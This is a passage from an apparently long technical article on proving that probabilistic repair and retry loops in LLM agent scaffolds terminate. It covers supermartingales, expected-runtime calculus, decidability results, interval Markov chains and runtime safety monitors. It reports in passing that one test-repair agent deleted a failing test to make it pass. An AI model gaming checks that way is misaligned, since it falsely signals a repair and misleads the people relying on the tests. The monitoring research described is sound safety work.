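| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | infinite | 40 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | ⅔ | infinite | 16,600 | 55 million |

Doubling the size of the suite makes no difference to the first agent, doubles the second agent's work and multiplies the third's by more than 3,000. With any finite suite, all three terminate almost surely and in finite expected time.

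Since the mean is finite, a ranking supermartingale exists even for the third agent. One is the expected number of repairs remaining, e₁ + e₂ + … + e_x, which falls by exactly one per repair on average. We can't use x itself, because it rises by 0.2 per repair on average when it is below 20. As *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (2016) notes, the method is complete for programs with countably many states and no demonic choice, in the sense that a ranking supermartingale exists whenever the expected running time is finite. But an engineer who already knows the expected number of remaining repairs doesn't need a supermartingale to prove that it is finite.

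A scaffold can avoid the long wait by running the full suite after every repair and undoing any repair that increased x, so that breakages no longer accumulate. Each failing test then takes 1/p repairs, and ten take 25 instead of 49,000. This works only if the suite detects the breakages. Undoing repairs can also leave the loop stuck, since some programs can't be fixed without first making more tests fail, for example by replacing a module that several tests depend on.

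### Loops inside loops

Many scaffolds have one repair loop inside another. Suppose each new patch must compile before the tests can run, and an inner loop fixes its y compilation errors one at a time. When y reaches zero, the scaffold runs the tests, x changes as before, and the model writes another patch, which may have any number of new compilation errors. Neither x nor y falls on average at every step, because x stays the same during the inner loop and y can rise when the model writes the next patch.

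*Lexicographic Ranking Supermartingales* (Agrawal, Chatterjee and Novotný, 2017) handles such programs with several non-negative measures, ranked by importance as dictionary order ranks the letters of a word. At every step, one measure must fall on average by at least a fixed amount. Measures more important than that one must not rise on average, while less important ones may change in any way that keeps them non-negative. Under these conditions, the program terminates almost surely.

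For the nested repair loop, the measures are (x, y). While the model fixes compilation errors, y falls on average and x stays the same. When the tests run, x falls by p − q on average, and the new value of y doesn't matter. The proof requires p > q in the outer loop and a similar average decrease in the inner loop.

The expected time can still be infinite. Suppose the outer loop finishes with probability ½ in each round, but round k takes at least 2^k inner steps because the patches keep growing. The loop ends in round k with probability 2^−k, so the expected total is at least 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Fioriti and Hermanns construct a program of this kind, where each loop on its own has a finite expected number of passes. Agrawal and colleagues give an extra restriction under which their method bounds the expected time.

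It is easy to get nested averages wrong. In a counterexample by Fioriti and Hermanns, the outer loop runs while X is positive and subtracts 1 from X at the end of each pass. X starts at 1. The inner loop flips a fair coin. On heads, it replaces X with 2(X − 1) and flips again. On tails, it sets X to 2 and ends. The average after one flip is

½·2(X − 1) + ½·2 = X,

so the inner loop seems to leave X unchanged on average, and the outer loop seems to make progress of 1 per pass. But the inner loop always ends with X = 2, the outer loop reduces this to 1, and the program runs forever.

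The mistake is to assume that an average which holds after each flip also holds when the inner loop ends. During a long run of heads, X goes from 1 to 0, −2, −6, −14 and so on. These rare negative values balance the average after any fixed number of flips, but the inner loop never ends on one of them. Fioriti and Hermanns repair the argument by adding conditions, such as requiring the measure to change by a bounded amount on average and the inner loop to have a finite expected number of passes. Requiring every measure to be non-negative also excludes this example.

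If fixes and breakages balance in the outer loop, an engineer can apply the 2018 rule at each level instead. McIver and colleagues do this for a fair random walk that pauses between moves. Its chance of moving falls from ½ to ⅓ to ¼ and so on as the pauses accumulate. They apply the rule once to prove that each pause ends, and again to prove that the walk reaches zero. They had not found a single measure that proves both.

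### What a real repair agent would have to supply

To use these proofs for a coding agent, an engineer needs a number x that measures the remaining work and a lower bound on how much x falls on average, both of which are hard to get.

The scaffold may not be able to measure x. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models long chains of requests to change the same software. For every model, the most common kind of first failure was breaking a feature unrelated to the request, at 37–55%. Language models assigned these labels, so the shares are only indicative. In 1,111 of 1,251 such cases, the change broke hidden tests for an earlier request in the same chain. The agent had never seen those tests, so it couldn't count their failures or undo the changes that caused them. A proof based on the visible tests would show only that the loop stops, possibly with many hidden failures.

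Even when x is visible, it can be a poor measure of repair. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), an agent repaired automated tests using only the results of rerunning them. Those results were too weak a signal when they varied from run to run or when an unstable environment caused the failures, and 3 of 10 groups of test scenarios never converged during the study. One scenario kept failing until the seventh retry, when the agent deleted the test. Deleting a test reduces x just as a genuine repair does, so the proof remains valid even though the loop terminates without repairing the test.

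The average fall is harder still to establish. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) measured how often models repaired wrong answers and damaged right ones when another model acted as judge. In a favourable setting, Qwen2.5-3B repaired 42.3% of wrong answers and damaged 2.0% of right ones. With deliberately mismatched prompts, it repaired 32.0% and damaged 78.6%, while Llama-3-8B repaired 5.1% and damaged 93.8%. The same kind of loop can therefore drift towards correct answers or away from them, depending on the model and the prompt.

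These rates also suggest that p and q depend on x, since a program with more passing tests has more to break. Suppose that repairs hit right and wrong answers at random, with repair rate α and damage rate β. If a share b of the answers is right, the average gain per repair is α(1 − b) − βb, which is zero at

b = α/(α + β).

In the favourable setting, this is 95.4%. With 1,000 answers, repairs would help on average until about 46 remained wrong, then do more harm than good. Repairs should work better with a test suite that identifies the failures, because the agent can leave the passing parts alone. *TDAD* (2026) found no patch that both solved its task and broke an existing test, which fits the assumption that a repair either fixes something or breaks something. However, this result covers one model and counts solved tasks, not individual tests.

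*Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) found that several repair tools made most of their gains in the first three to four repairs. As with the debugging loops, this could be because easy failures disappear first. Either way, an average over all repairs would overstate progress on the last few failures. If a suite contains one test that the agent can never fix, x can fall quickly on average for a long time, but the loop will never stop.

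The proof can still work if the number of failures tends to rise near the end. Suppose that p = 0.5 and q = 0.3 while at least two tests fail, but p drops to 0.1 when only one hard test is left. From x = 1, the number of failures now rises by 0.2 on average, so V = x is no longer a ranking supermartingale. Instead, let V = 5x + 20 for x ≥ 1 and V = 0 at x = 0. From x = 1, the expected next value of V is 0.1·0 + 0.3·30 + 0.6·25 = 24, down from 25. From any larger x, V also falls by exactly one on average. Starting from ten failures, the loop therefore takes 70 repairs on average, compared with 50 if p stayed at 0.5.

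This calculation requires p and q for each x, which an engineer would have to estimate from recorded repairs. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, it takes about 73 repairs to bring the 95% margin of error on p − q down to the difference itself, 0.2. With p = 0.41 and q = 0.39, it takes about 7,700, although fixing ten failures takes only 500 on average. When fixes and breakages nearly balance, checking the premise can therefore take far more repairs than the job itself. Published papers on repair agents rarely report checking it. *Evidence-Driven LLM Agent for C-to-Synthesizable-C Conversion and Verification* (2026) formally defines its repair loop for code that will become hardware, but states that the definitions do not prove convergence.

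## Automated checking of termination and expected runtime

If an engineer knows the probabilities in a retry loop, software can check a proof that the loop stops, and can sometimes find the proof itself. Bounding the expected cost is often better than bounding the probability of stopping. If every attempt costs at least some fixed positive amount, a finite expected cost also implies almost-sure termination.

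### Computing a runtime backwards

Kaminski, Katoen and colleagues (2016), in *Weakest Precondition Reasoning for Expected Run-Times of Probabilistic Programs*, introduced a calculus that derives a program's expected runtime from its text, starting with the last statement. Suppose that everything after a statement takes f units of time on average, where f may depend on the program's variables. Then ert[C](f) is the expected time for the statement C and everything after it:

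```
ert[skip](f)                   = 1 + f
ert[x := random value](f)      = 1 + average of f over the new values of x
ert[A; B](f)                   = ert[A](ert[B](f))
ert[A with prob. p, else B](f) = 1 + p·ert[A](f) + (1 − p)·ert[B](f)
ert[A or B, demonic](f)        = max(ert[A](f), ert[B](f))
```

The demonic rule assumes the worst case, so it takes the larger value for expected runtime and the smaller value for the probability of stopping.

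One of their examples amounts to a retry loop with p = ½ and a limit of two attempts. The program flips a coin and records a success on heads. On tails it flips again and records a success or a failure. Each flip and each recording takes 1 unit, and nothing runs after the program, so f = 0. The second flip and its recording take 1 + ½·1 + ½·1 = 2 units, so the expected runtime of the whole program is 1 + ½·1 + ½·2 = 2.5 units.

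Kaminski and colleagues note that what to count toward the runtime is a design choice. For a retry loop, it makes sense to count only the attempts.

### Bounding a loop with a guess

A loop has no last pass to start from. If each attempt costs c and passes with probability p, the expected cost X of the loop satisfies

X = c + (1 − p)·X.

Both c/p and infinity solve this equation, and the expected cost is the smallest solution, c/p. In a more complicated loop, the smallest solution can be hard to calculate, so Kaminski and colleagues substitute a guess I for X on the right-hand side. If the result is at most I, then I is an upper bound on the expected cost. Here I = c/p gives c + (1 − p)·c/p = c/p, so c/p is an upper bound.

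To see why the rule works, let X_k be the expected runtime of the first k attempts. X₀ is zero, which is at most I. Applying the right-hand side to X_k gives X_{k+1}, and a larger input never gives a smaller output. So if X_k is at most I, then X_{k+1} is at most the right-hand side at I, which is at most I. Every X_k is therefore at most I, and so is their limit, the expected runtime of the whole loop.

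A loop's exact expected runtime always passes this check, so every loop has a perfect guess. Kaminski and colleagues say that checking a guess is usually fairly easy when the loop body contains no other loop, but that finding one is among the hardest parts of the work.

Proving a lower bound requires a sequence of guesses. The first must be at most the expected runtime of one attempt, and each later guess must be at most the right-hand side of the equation evaluated at the previous guess. The limit of the sequence is then a lower bound. A single guess isn't enough because it can solve the equation exactly and still be too high, as infinity does above.

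### When each failure makes the next attempt cost more

A scaffold that adds every failure to the prompt pays for a longer prompt each time. Suppose that attempt n costs n units and that p stays constant. If X(n) is the expected cost from attempt n onwards, then

X(n) = n + (1 − p)·X(n + 1).

Try a guess of the form I(n) = an + b. Matching the coefficients of n gives a = 1/p, and the constants then give b = (1 − p)/p². The cost from the first attempt is

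I(1) = 1/p + (1 − p)/p² = 1/p².

This is the exact mean. With p = 0.1, the loop makes 10 attempts and uses 100 units on average. A run of ten attempts uses only 55 units, but long runs raise the average. If p varies but never falls below ε, the same guess with ε in place of p passes the check, so the expected total is at most 1/ε² units.

Real prompts also have a fixed part. If the first attempt uses s prompt tokens, each failure lengthens the prompt by g, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected total is s/p + g(1 − p)/p². With s = 2,000, g = 1,000 and p = 0.1, that is 110,000 prompt tokens. A scaffold that discards the history uses an expected 20,000 at the same p. To match that total, keeping the history would have to raise the chance of success on every attempt after the first from 0.1 to about 0.28.

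The cost can also double each time, for example if every output repeats the whole prompt and the scaffold appends it. Let m be the price of the next attempt, starting at 1, and let p = 0.5. The equation is X(m) = m + ½·X(2m). For a lower bound, take the guesses I_k(m) = (k + 1)·m. The first is m, the price of one attempt, and each leads to the next:

m + ½·(k + 1)·2m = (k + 2)·m.

These guesses grow without limit, so the expected cost is infinite, even though the loop stops with probability one and makes two attempts on average. Attempt n happens with probability 2^−(n−1) and costs 2^(n−1) units, so it adds one unit to the expected cost. With a limit of 20 attempts, the expected cost is 20 units, but one run in 524,288 reaches the last attempt and costs over a million units.

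More generally, if the price grows by a factor r after each failure, the expected cost is finite only if r(1 − p) < 1, in which case it equals 1/(1 − r(1 − p)). If the price doubles (r = 2), the expected cost is 5 units for p = 0.6 and 50 for p = 0.51.

The step after a retry loop may take longer than the loop itself. Kaminski and colleagues analyse a program that doubles a number x until a fair coin ends the loop, then counts x down to zero. Each loop has a finite expected runtime from any starting state, but running one after the other takes infinite expected time. A scaffold could have the same problem if its log doubled with every retry and a final step read the whole log. Measuring the average time of each part separately wouldn't reveal this.

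### What the tools do

Many tools do a larger version of the calculation that gave a and b above. They fix the form of the bound, turn the check into constraints on its coefficients, and pass the constraints to a solver. Absynth and KoAT search for upper bounds on the expected cost of programs with integer variables. For loops with polynomial updates, Amber tries to prove or refute both almost-sure and positive almost-sure termination. Other researchers train a neural network to act as a ranking supermartingale (a measure that falls on average) and have a solver check it. With Caesar, the tool behind *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2023), the user writes the guess and the tool checks it.

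A tool can fail to find a bound that exists. *Deciding Termination of Simple Randomized Loops* (Meyer and Giesl, 2025) points out that searching for supermartingales of a fixed form is incomplete. For example, the doubling loop with p = 0.6 has an expected remaining cost of 5m, which is linear in the price m but exponential in the attempt number n, where it equals 5·2^(n−1). A search for a polynomial bound succeeds if the program stores m and fails if it stores only n.

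A guess is worth checking by machine even when a person found it. Kaminski and colleagues had to correct the guess in their published analysis of the random walk, although they were right that the expected runtime is infinite.

None of these tools takes a language model as input. The user must replace each model call with a random choice and supply its success probability p. The result is a theorem about that program, and it applies to the real loop only if p, which must be estimated from data, is right. For a plain retry loop, the expected number of attempts is 1/p, and no software is needed to calculate it. The tools are more useful for a scaffold with several counters or nested loops, where it is easy to make mistakes by hand.

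### Why no tool can settle every program

*On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2015) determines how hard these questions are in general, using the *arithmetical hierarchy*. This hierarchy classifies yes-or-no questions by how often "there is" and "for every" must alternate in front of a condition that a computer can check.

- Σ⁰₁ contains questions of the form "there is a k such that…". One example is whether an ordinary program halts on a given input. As *Intersection Types and (Positive) Almost-Sure Termination* (2020) explains, every terminating computation has a finite certificate that a computer can check. A program that runs forever may never give itself away.
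- Π⁰₁ contains questions of the form "for every k…", such as whether a program runs forever. Here only a "no" is sure to have a finite certificate.
- Σ⁰₂ has the form "there is an x such that for every y…".
- Π⁰₂ has the form "for every x there is a y such that…".
- Π⁰₃ has the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z…".

A question is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and a computer can translate every other question in the class into it. Each question below is complete for its class:

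| Question | Form | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Does an ordinary program halt on one input? | there is a number of steps k | Σ⁰₁ |
| Does it halt on all inputs? | for every input there is a k | Π⁰₂ |
| Does a random program stop almost surely on one input? | for every δ > 0 there is a k such that it stops within k steps with probability above 1 − δ | Π⁰₂ |
| Does it do so on all inputs? | for every input and every δ there is a k | Π⁰₂ |
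| Is its expected time finite on one input? | there is a bound c such that for every k the first k steps contribute less than c | Σ⁰₂ |
| Is it finite on all inputs? | for every input there is a c such that for every k | Π⁰₃ |

The last row shows why finite expected time is harder to decide for all inputs than almost-sure termination. "For every input" merges with "for every δ" in the termination question, but in the expected-time question "for every input" comes before "there is a bound c" and adds another quantifier alternation.

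On a single input, neither almost-sure termination nor finite expected runtime is simply harder to check than the other. A computer that could answer every halting question could confirm that the expected runtime is finite by testing whether it is at most 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. It could refute almost-sure termination in a similar way, but it couldn't always confirm it.

The proof for almost-sure termination uses a program that could easily occur in a checker. Suppose a model writes a program Q, and the checker runs Q on a random input without a timeout. If every input has a positive chance of being drawn, the check ends with probability one exactly when Q halts on all inputs. A method that could decide almost-sure termination would therefore decide this version of the halting problem.

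Even when a program obviously terminates almost surely, it can be impossible to decide whether its expected time is finite. To show this, Kaminski and Katoen build a program that simulates Q on one input after another. After each simulated step, it flips a fair coin to decide whether to continue, so it stops almost surely whatever Q does. Whenever Q halts on an input, the program runs 2^x useless steps, where x is the number of coin flips so far. The program gets that far with probability 2^−x, so each halt adds one step to the expected time, just as each attempt in the doubling loop adds one unit to the expected cost. If Q halts on every input, these additions never end and the expected time is infinite. If Q runs forever on some input, the simulation never gets past that input and the expected time is finite.

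Checking whether the expected runtime is finite is harder still when the program contains demonic choices, because it must be finite whatever an opponent chooses. *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2023) proves that this problem is Π¹₁-complete, which puts it beyond the arithmetical hierarchy, while almost-sure termination stays in Π⁰₂.

In a simplified version of their example, an opponent may gamble as often as it likes. Each gamble ends the program with probability ½ and otherwise quadruples the work left to do. An opponent who plans n gambles and then lets the program finish causes 4^n steps with probability 2^−n, or 2^n steps on average. This mean is finite for every n, but no single number bounds it for all opponents. A ranking supermartingale would provide such a bound, so this program has none. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana instead measure the remaining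 work with *ordinals*, which extend the whole numbers beyond the finite ones. The first infinite ordinal, ω, is larger than every whole number. A countdown from ω must drop to some whole number on its first step, so it always ends, but no bound on its length can be given in advance.

### What "relatively complete" leaves undone

Despite these results, a single proof rule can cover every almost-surely terminating program. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana give one in *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* and describe it as the solution to a 40-year-old problem. The rule uses a measure V that never rises on average and a measure U that shows every reachable state has a finite path to the end. Further conditions ensure that the program almost surely stops or leaves any region where V is bounded. For the walk whose fixes and breakages balance only in the limit, U can be x,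 the number of failing tests, and V can be the sum 1 + ½ + … + 1/x.

The 2018 rule of McIver and colleagues uses one measure for both purposes. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana prove that this rule is also relatively complete, although researchers, including some who had worked on it, had believed it was incomplete. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana prefer separate measures because U then matches the intuitive distance to termination.

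"Relatively complete" means that the rule reduces termination to finitely many arithmetic statements, and that every almost-surely terminating program has measures that make those statements true.

Someone must find the measures, and the completeness proof shows that V exists without giving a practical way to calculate it. The proof lists the reachable states and builds V from the probabilities of ever reaching states far down the list. Those probabilities are usually at least as hard to find as a proof of termination.

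Someone must then prove the arithmetic statements that the rule produces, and this can be as hard as any problem in number theory. For example, a program might draw a random even number from 4 upwards, giving each one a positive probability, and search for two primes that add up to it, looping forever if there are none. This program terminates almost surely exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so proving the statements that the rule produces for it is at least as hard as proving the conjecture.

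No improvement to the rule could remove this second task. If a proof system proved every true statement of arithmetic and no false ones, a computer could list its proofs until it found one for the program in question. Almost-sure termination would then belong to Σ⁰₁, which would contradict Kaminski and Katoen's theorem.

The rule covers demonic choices between finitely many options and random choices with discrete outcomes, so it suits a model that picks tokens from a finite vocabulary. It doesn't extend to finite expected runtime under demonic choice, because ordinary arithmetic can't express all the proofs this property needs.

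### Loops simple enough to decide

The hardness results apply to programs in general, but algorithms can decide some useful classes. If a scaffold stores only a bounded amount of data and doesn't have too many states, an algorithm can apply the earlier rule for finite Markov chains.

Some loops with unbounded variables are also decidable. Meyer and Giesl cite earlier work on loops with a single linear condition and updates that add fixed constants with fixed probabilities. The repair loop with constant p and q and no upper limit on x belongs to this class.

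Meyer and Giesl give an algorithm that decides whether the expected runtime of certain randomized loops is finite for all inputs. If it isn't, the algorithm can find an input for which it is infinite. The loop must continue while certain linear combinations of its variables are positive, and each pass must apply one of two linear updates, A with probability p or B with probability 1 − p. The updates must *commute*, meaning that their order makes no difference, so for a given input the state depends only on how often the loop has applied each one. They must also be *diagonalizable*, meaning that in suitable coordinates each update just multiplies every coordinate by a number. Meyer and Giesl provide a prototype called SiRop.

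Suppose that x measures the errors in a document and each revision either halves or doubles it:

```
while x > y and y > 0:
    x := x/2   with probability p
    x := 2·x   otherwise
```

Here y is the acceptable error level. The logarithm of x goes up or down by a fixed amount on each pass, so the expected runtime is finite exactly when p is above ½. At p = ½ the logarithm follows a fair random walk, so the loop still stops almost surely.

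A small change can exclude a loop from the class. A debugging loop whose chance of success falls as 1/(n + 1) doesn't qualify, because p must be fixed. The repair loop doesn't qualify either, because the update that adds 1 to x isn't diagonalizable, but the earlier result covers that loop.

### Types that record the chance of leaving a loop

A programming language can also rule out endless loops through its *types*, the descriptions of a program's inputs and outputs that a compiler checks before the program runs. *Probabilistic Simple Types for Almost-Sure Termination (Extended Version)* (2026) presents a system whose types list the ways code can end and the probability of each. Suppose an attempt passes with probability 0.3, reports an unfixable error with probability 0.1, and triggers a retry with probability 0.6. To type the loop, the system removes the retry and divides the other probabilities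 by 1 − 0.6. The loop therefore passes with probability 0.75 and reports an error with probability 0.25.

The rule applies only if the probability of a retry is below one. The main theorem is that the sum of the probabilities in a type is a lower bound on the probability of termination, so a program terminates almost surely if this sum is one. The simplest programs in the system correspond to finite Markov chains. For these programs, an algorithm can compute the types, and the expected runtime is finite.

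The full language doesn't have this second guarantee, because a program can store a function and change it during the loop. In one correctly typed example, each pass is equally likely to end the loop or to replace the stored function with one that calls the old function twice. Running the stored function after the loop takes infinite expected time, for the same reason as in the doubled log example.

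The system also rejects every loop whose exit probability changes between iterations. It is right to reject a loop that exits with probability ½, then ¼, then 1/16, squaring the probability each time, since 35% of its runs never stop. But it also rejects loops whose exit probability rises, even though they stop almost surely. The paper suggests lifting this restriction by allowing variables for probabilities in the types.

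## Agent scaffolds with unknown success rates: parametric and interval Markov chains

Engineers seldom know the exact success rates in a scaffold. A *parametric* Markov chain represents them as symbols, so one calculation covers all their possible values. An *interval* Markov chain gives each rate a range, which can come from test runs. Engineers can use either kind to check whether a loop's termination depends on the unmeasured rates.

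### One scaffold with three unknown rates

Suppose a model drafts a program that passes the checker with probability p. If the draft fails, the model tries to repair it. The repair passes with probability r, or crashes the scaffold with probability c, perhaps by damaging the working folder. Otherwise, the scaffold asks for a new draft.

```
draft:    pass, probability p               → done
          fail, probability 1 − p           → repair
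repair:   pass, probability r               → done
          crash, probability c              → crashed
          otherwise, probability 1 − r − c  → draft
```

Let x be the probability that a run which starts at the draft ends in "done". Following the arrows gives

x = p + (1 − p)·(r + (1 − r − c)·x),

and solving for x gives

x = (p + (1 − p)r) / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r − c)).

With p = 0.3, r = 0.4 and c = 0.05, this is 0.58/0.615, or 0.943. The other 5.7% of runs crash.

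If c = 0, the denominator becomes 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r) = p + (1 − p)r, which equals the numerator. The scaffold then finishes with probability one unless p and r are both zero. An engineer who can rule out crashes therefore needs to know only that at least one of the two rates is positive. If crashes are possible and p is below one, x is below one whatever the other rates are.

The formula is easier to read as a ratio. For every run that crashes, the number that finish is, on average,

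(p/(1 − p) + r) / c.

To finish 95% of runs, the scaffold needs a ratio of 19, so with p = 0.3 and r = 0.4 the crash rate c can't exceed 4.4%. An engineer can also use the ratio to decide what to improve. Halving c raises x from 94.3% to 97.1%, while adding 0.1 to p raises it to 95.5% and adding 0.1 to r raises it to 94.9%.

### How a model checker finds the formula

PRISM and Storm, two programs that calculate probabilities in Markov models, can derive such formulas automatically. Their usual method is *state elimination*, which removes the intermediate states one at a time and adds direct transitions that preserve the probability of reaching the goal. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) compares this to turning a finite automaton into a regular expression.

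In the draft-and-repair scaffold, the program first removes the repair state. A run at the draft state now has three possible transitions:

```
draft → done       p + (1 − p)r
draft → crashed    (1 − p)c
draft → draft      (1 − p)(1 − r − c)
```

The last transition returns to its starting state. To remove it, the program divides the other two probabilities by one minus the probability of returning, which gives the formula for x. This division sums the same geometric series as in a simple retry loop. If the run is certain to return, as it is when all three rates are zero, the formula gives 0/0, although the true probability of finishing is 0.

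*Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019) describes how Storm uses the same method for expected costs. Here the expected number of model calls is

(2 − p) / (p + (1 − p)(r + c)),

which is 2.8 at the original rates.

For larger scaffolds, the formula can become unmanageable. Jansen and colleagues give a chain with n parameters whose formula is (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − x_n), which has 2^n terms when multiplied out. The order in which the program removes states also makes a large difference. Still, for a model of an electronic circuit with about 300,000 states, they report a formula of 4,640 terms that took about 90 seconds to compute, and few scaffolds need a model that large.

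### Replacing numbers with ranges

Now suppose that the engineer knows only that p is between 0.1 and 0.3, r between 0.2 and 0.4, and c between 0.02 and 0.08. The ratio above rises with p and r and falls with c. The lowest chance of finishing therefore comes from the smallest p and r and the largest c:

0.28/0.352 = 0.795.

The opposite choices give 0.58/0.594 = 0.976. So between 79.5% and 97.6% of runs finish.

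Different parameter values minimise the chance of finishing and maximise the expected number of model calls. The scaffold makes the most calls, 6.4 on average, when p, r and c are all as small as possible, because a crash ends the run and prevents later calls. At the values that minimise the chance of finishing, it makes 5.4 on average. An engineer who wants to bound both quantities therefore needs two separate calculations.

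In a larger chain, it may not be obvious which end of each range is worse. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes *parameter lifting*, which checks a whole range of values without deriving a formula. At each state, the program can choose either end of every range that applies there, and it calculates the best and worst results over all these choices. If the worst result meets the requirement, so does every combination of rates in the ranges.

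### A fixed rate and a changing rate

"Between 0.1 and 0.3" can mean that p has one fixed but unknown value, or that p may take a different value at every draft. In the draft-and-repair scaffold, the probability of finishing has the same range in both cases, because each rate applies at only one state and an opponent who could change it would choose the same end of its range every time.

The two cases differ when one unknown rate affects several states. Suppose that a model acts as judge and says no with probability y, whatever the question. The scaffold first asks it whether to accept a draft. If the judge says no, the scaffold asks whether to abandon the task, and if the judge says no again, the scaffold requests another draft. With a fixed y, the scaffold ends with an accepted draft with probability

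(1 − y)/(1 − y²) = 1/(1 + y).

If y is between 0.4 and 0.7, this is between 58.8% and 71.4%. But if y can change, an opponent can make the judge lenient about drafts and reluctant to abandon tasks, or the reverse. The range then widens to 41.7% to 83.3%.

Parameter lifting always calculates the wider range because it treats each occurrence of y as a separate choice. Its bounds are therefore safe but sometimes too pessimistic. Jansen and colleagues use a chain with the same conflict, for which lifting gives an upper limit of 47/60, or 78.3%, on the probability of reaching a certain state. This proves that the chain meets their requirement of at most 80%, although the true maximum for a fixed y is 62.9%.

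Splitting the range of y reduces the error. If the program treats y from 0.4 to 0.55 and from 0.55 to 0.7 as separate cases, the range for the judge scaffold narrows to 48.8% to 76.9%. More splits bring the result closer to the true range for a fixed y. However, the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Jansen and colleagues suggest a practical limit of about 15 parameters when the same parameters affect many states.

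The difference between a fixed and a changing rate also matters for almost-sure termination. Suppose the draft-and-repair scaffold has c = 0, and p and r can each be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, inclusive. Both rates may then be zero, in which case no run finishes. The lowest possible x is therefore 0, rather than slightly below 1, and the guarantee is lost completely.

More generally, Jansen and colleagues describe the probability of reaching a goal as a *lower semi-continuous* function of the parameters, so it can drop suddenly at a point but can't jump up there. Here x equals 1 for every positive p and r, however small, and drops to 0 when both reach zero, so its value at zero can't be inferred from values nearby.

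Suppose instead that both rates are positive but can be arbitrarily small. If the rates are fixed, the scaffold still finishes almost surely, but the expected number of calls has no finite upper bound across the possible rates. If the rates can change during a run, almost-sure termination can fail. For example, if the nth check passes with probability 1/(n + 1)², every value is positive and below 0.4, but half the runs never finish, as in the debugging loop with the same sequence. A uniform positive lower bound on either p or r rules this out.

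When crashes are possible, small rates are harmful even if they are fixed. If p, r and c are all one in a million, the scaffold finishes two-thirds of its runs. If c rises to one in a thousand, it finishes only 0.2% of them.

### What test runs can establish

To get a range for p on one task, an engineer can run n independent attempts and count the passes. The usual exact 95% interval leaves out values of p that are too low or too high to explain the count, allowing a 2.5% chance of error on each side. With one pass in 100 attempts, the lower limit is the p at which the chance of at least one pass is 2.5%:

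1 − (1 − p)^100 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.00025.

The expected number of attempts could therefore be as high as 3,950, although the obvious estimate is 100. The table shows how quickly a few more passes improve this:

| Passes in 100 attempts | Lower limit on p | Expected attempts, obvious estimate | Expected attempts, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | infinite |
| 1 | 0.00025 | 100 | 3,950 |
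| 2 | 0.0024 | 50 | 411 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 20 | 61 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 10 | 20 |

With no passes, the lower limit on the success probability is zero for any number of attempts. A single pass shows that the probability is positive, since an output with probability zero can't occur. If later attempts are independent and use the same prompt and sampler, the loop therefore terminates almost surely, although how long it takes is still uncertain.

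One crash proves that the crash rate c is positive, but no number of crash-free repairs proves that it is zero. After 100 crash-free repairs, c could still be 3.6%. With p = 0.3 and r = 0.4, the scaffold might then finish only 95.8% of its runs. The engineer needs about 440 crash-free repairs to support a claim that 99% of runs finish. A claim of 100% requires an argument about the scaffold's code rather than more test runs.

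When several rates are estimated from data, the chances of error can add up. If the intervals for p, r and c each have 95% confidence, the confidence that all three contain the true rates may be as low as 85%. An engineer who wants 95% confidence in the final answer can use a 98.3% interval for each rate.

### Fitting chains to records of agents

Unlike the scaffold above, an agent that plans, searches and calls tools has no obvious states, so somebody must first decide which situations count as the same. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this with yes-or-no statements chosen by experts. For a household robot, these might be "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "more than ten minutes have passed". Each possible combination of answers is one state. The program then counts the transitions between states in recorded runs. In one example, the agent turned on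 the stove in 31 of the 184 steps that began with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen, which gives a probability of 16.8%.

ProbGuard, the resulting system, uses this chain to predict danger. At each step it looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe, which PRISM has calculated, and intervenes if the probability is below a threshold. Wang and colleagues tested it on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

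| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent if the chance of staying safe is below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent in its prompt at the same threshold | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The warnings reduced unsafe runs by 65% while preserving most task completions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a 65% reduction in arguing for runtime monitoring, but rates the certainty of seven of the field's nine main claims as very low.

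These results show that the monitor is useful, but not that its probabilities are accurate. Wang and colleagues fitted each chain to 30 runs. By their analysis, the household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 runs to keep the error in the predicted probability below 0.1 with 95% confidence. A monitor can still work well if it ranks dangerous states above safe ones, but a correct ranking is not enough for a proof about termination, because the proof depends on which probabilities are exactly zero.

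*Measuring the Unmeasurable*, the April 2026 study that supplied the formula for success within d steps, builds the states automatically with a program called TraceToChain. The program describes each step by features such as the type of tool and whether the step is a retry. It groups similar steps into clusters and treats each cluster as a state, typically "plan", "tool call" or "retry". Two further states represent success and fatal failure.

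TraceToChain also tests whether the chain fits. The first test compares the number of steps in successful runs with the number the chain predicts. The second checks whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves predictions of the next state enough to justify the extra parameters. Both tests are necessary. On 15 sets of artificial runs in which the previous state did matter, the first test always accepted the chain and the second always rejected it.

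For the main experiment, the researchers generated 400 runs for each of seven artificial agents, fitted a chain to half of them and compared its predictions with the other half. The predicted share of runs that had succeeded by a given step was never more than 5.3 percentage points from the observed share. All seven chains passed the tests. But the runs came from Markov chains with some noise added, so the experiment shows only that TraceToChain can recover such a chain when one exists. The paper states that it doesn't prove that real agents behave this way, and leaves tests on real benchmark runs for later.

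### Smoothing can create the guarantee

Like the older language models that counted word sequences, both systems use smoothing. Their version, *Laplace smoothing*, adds one imaginary observation to each transition count. In TraceToChain, the estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is

(c_ij + 1) / (c_i + m + 2),

where c_ij counts the recorded transitions from i to j, c_i counts all recorded transitions out of i, and m is the number of clusters. The 2 is for the success and failure states.

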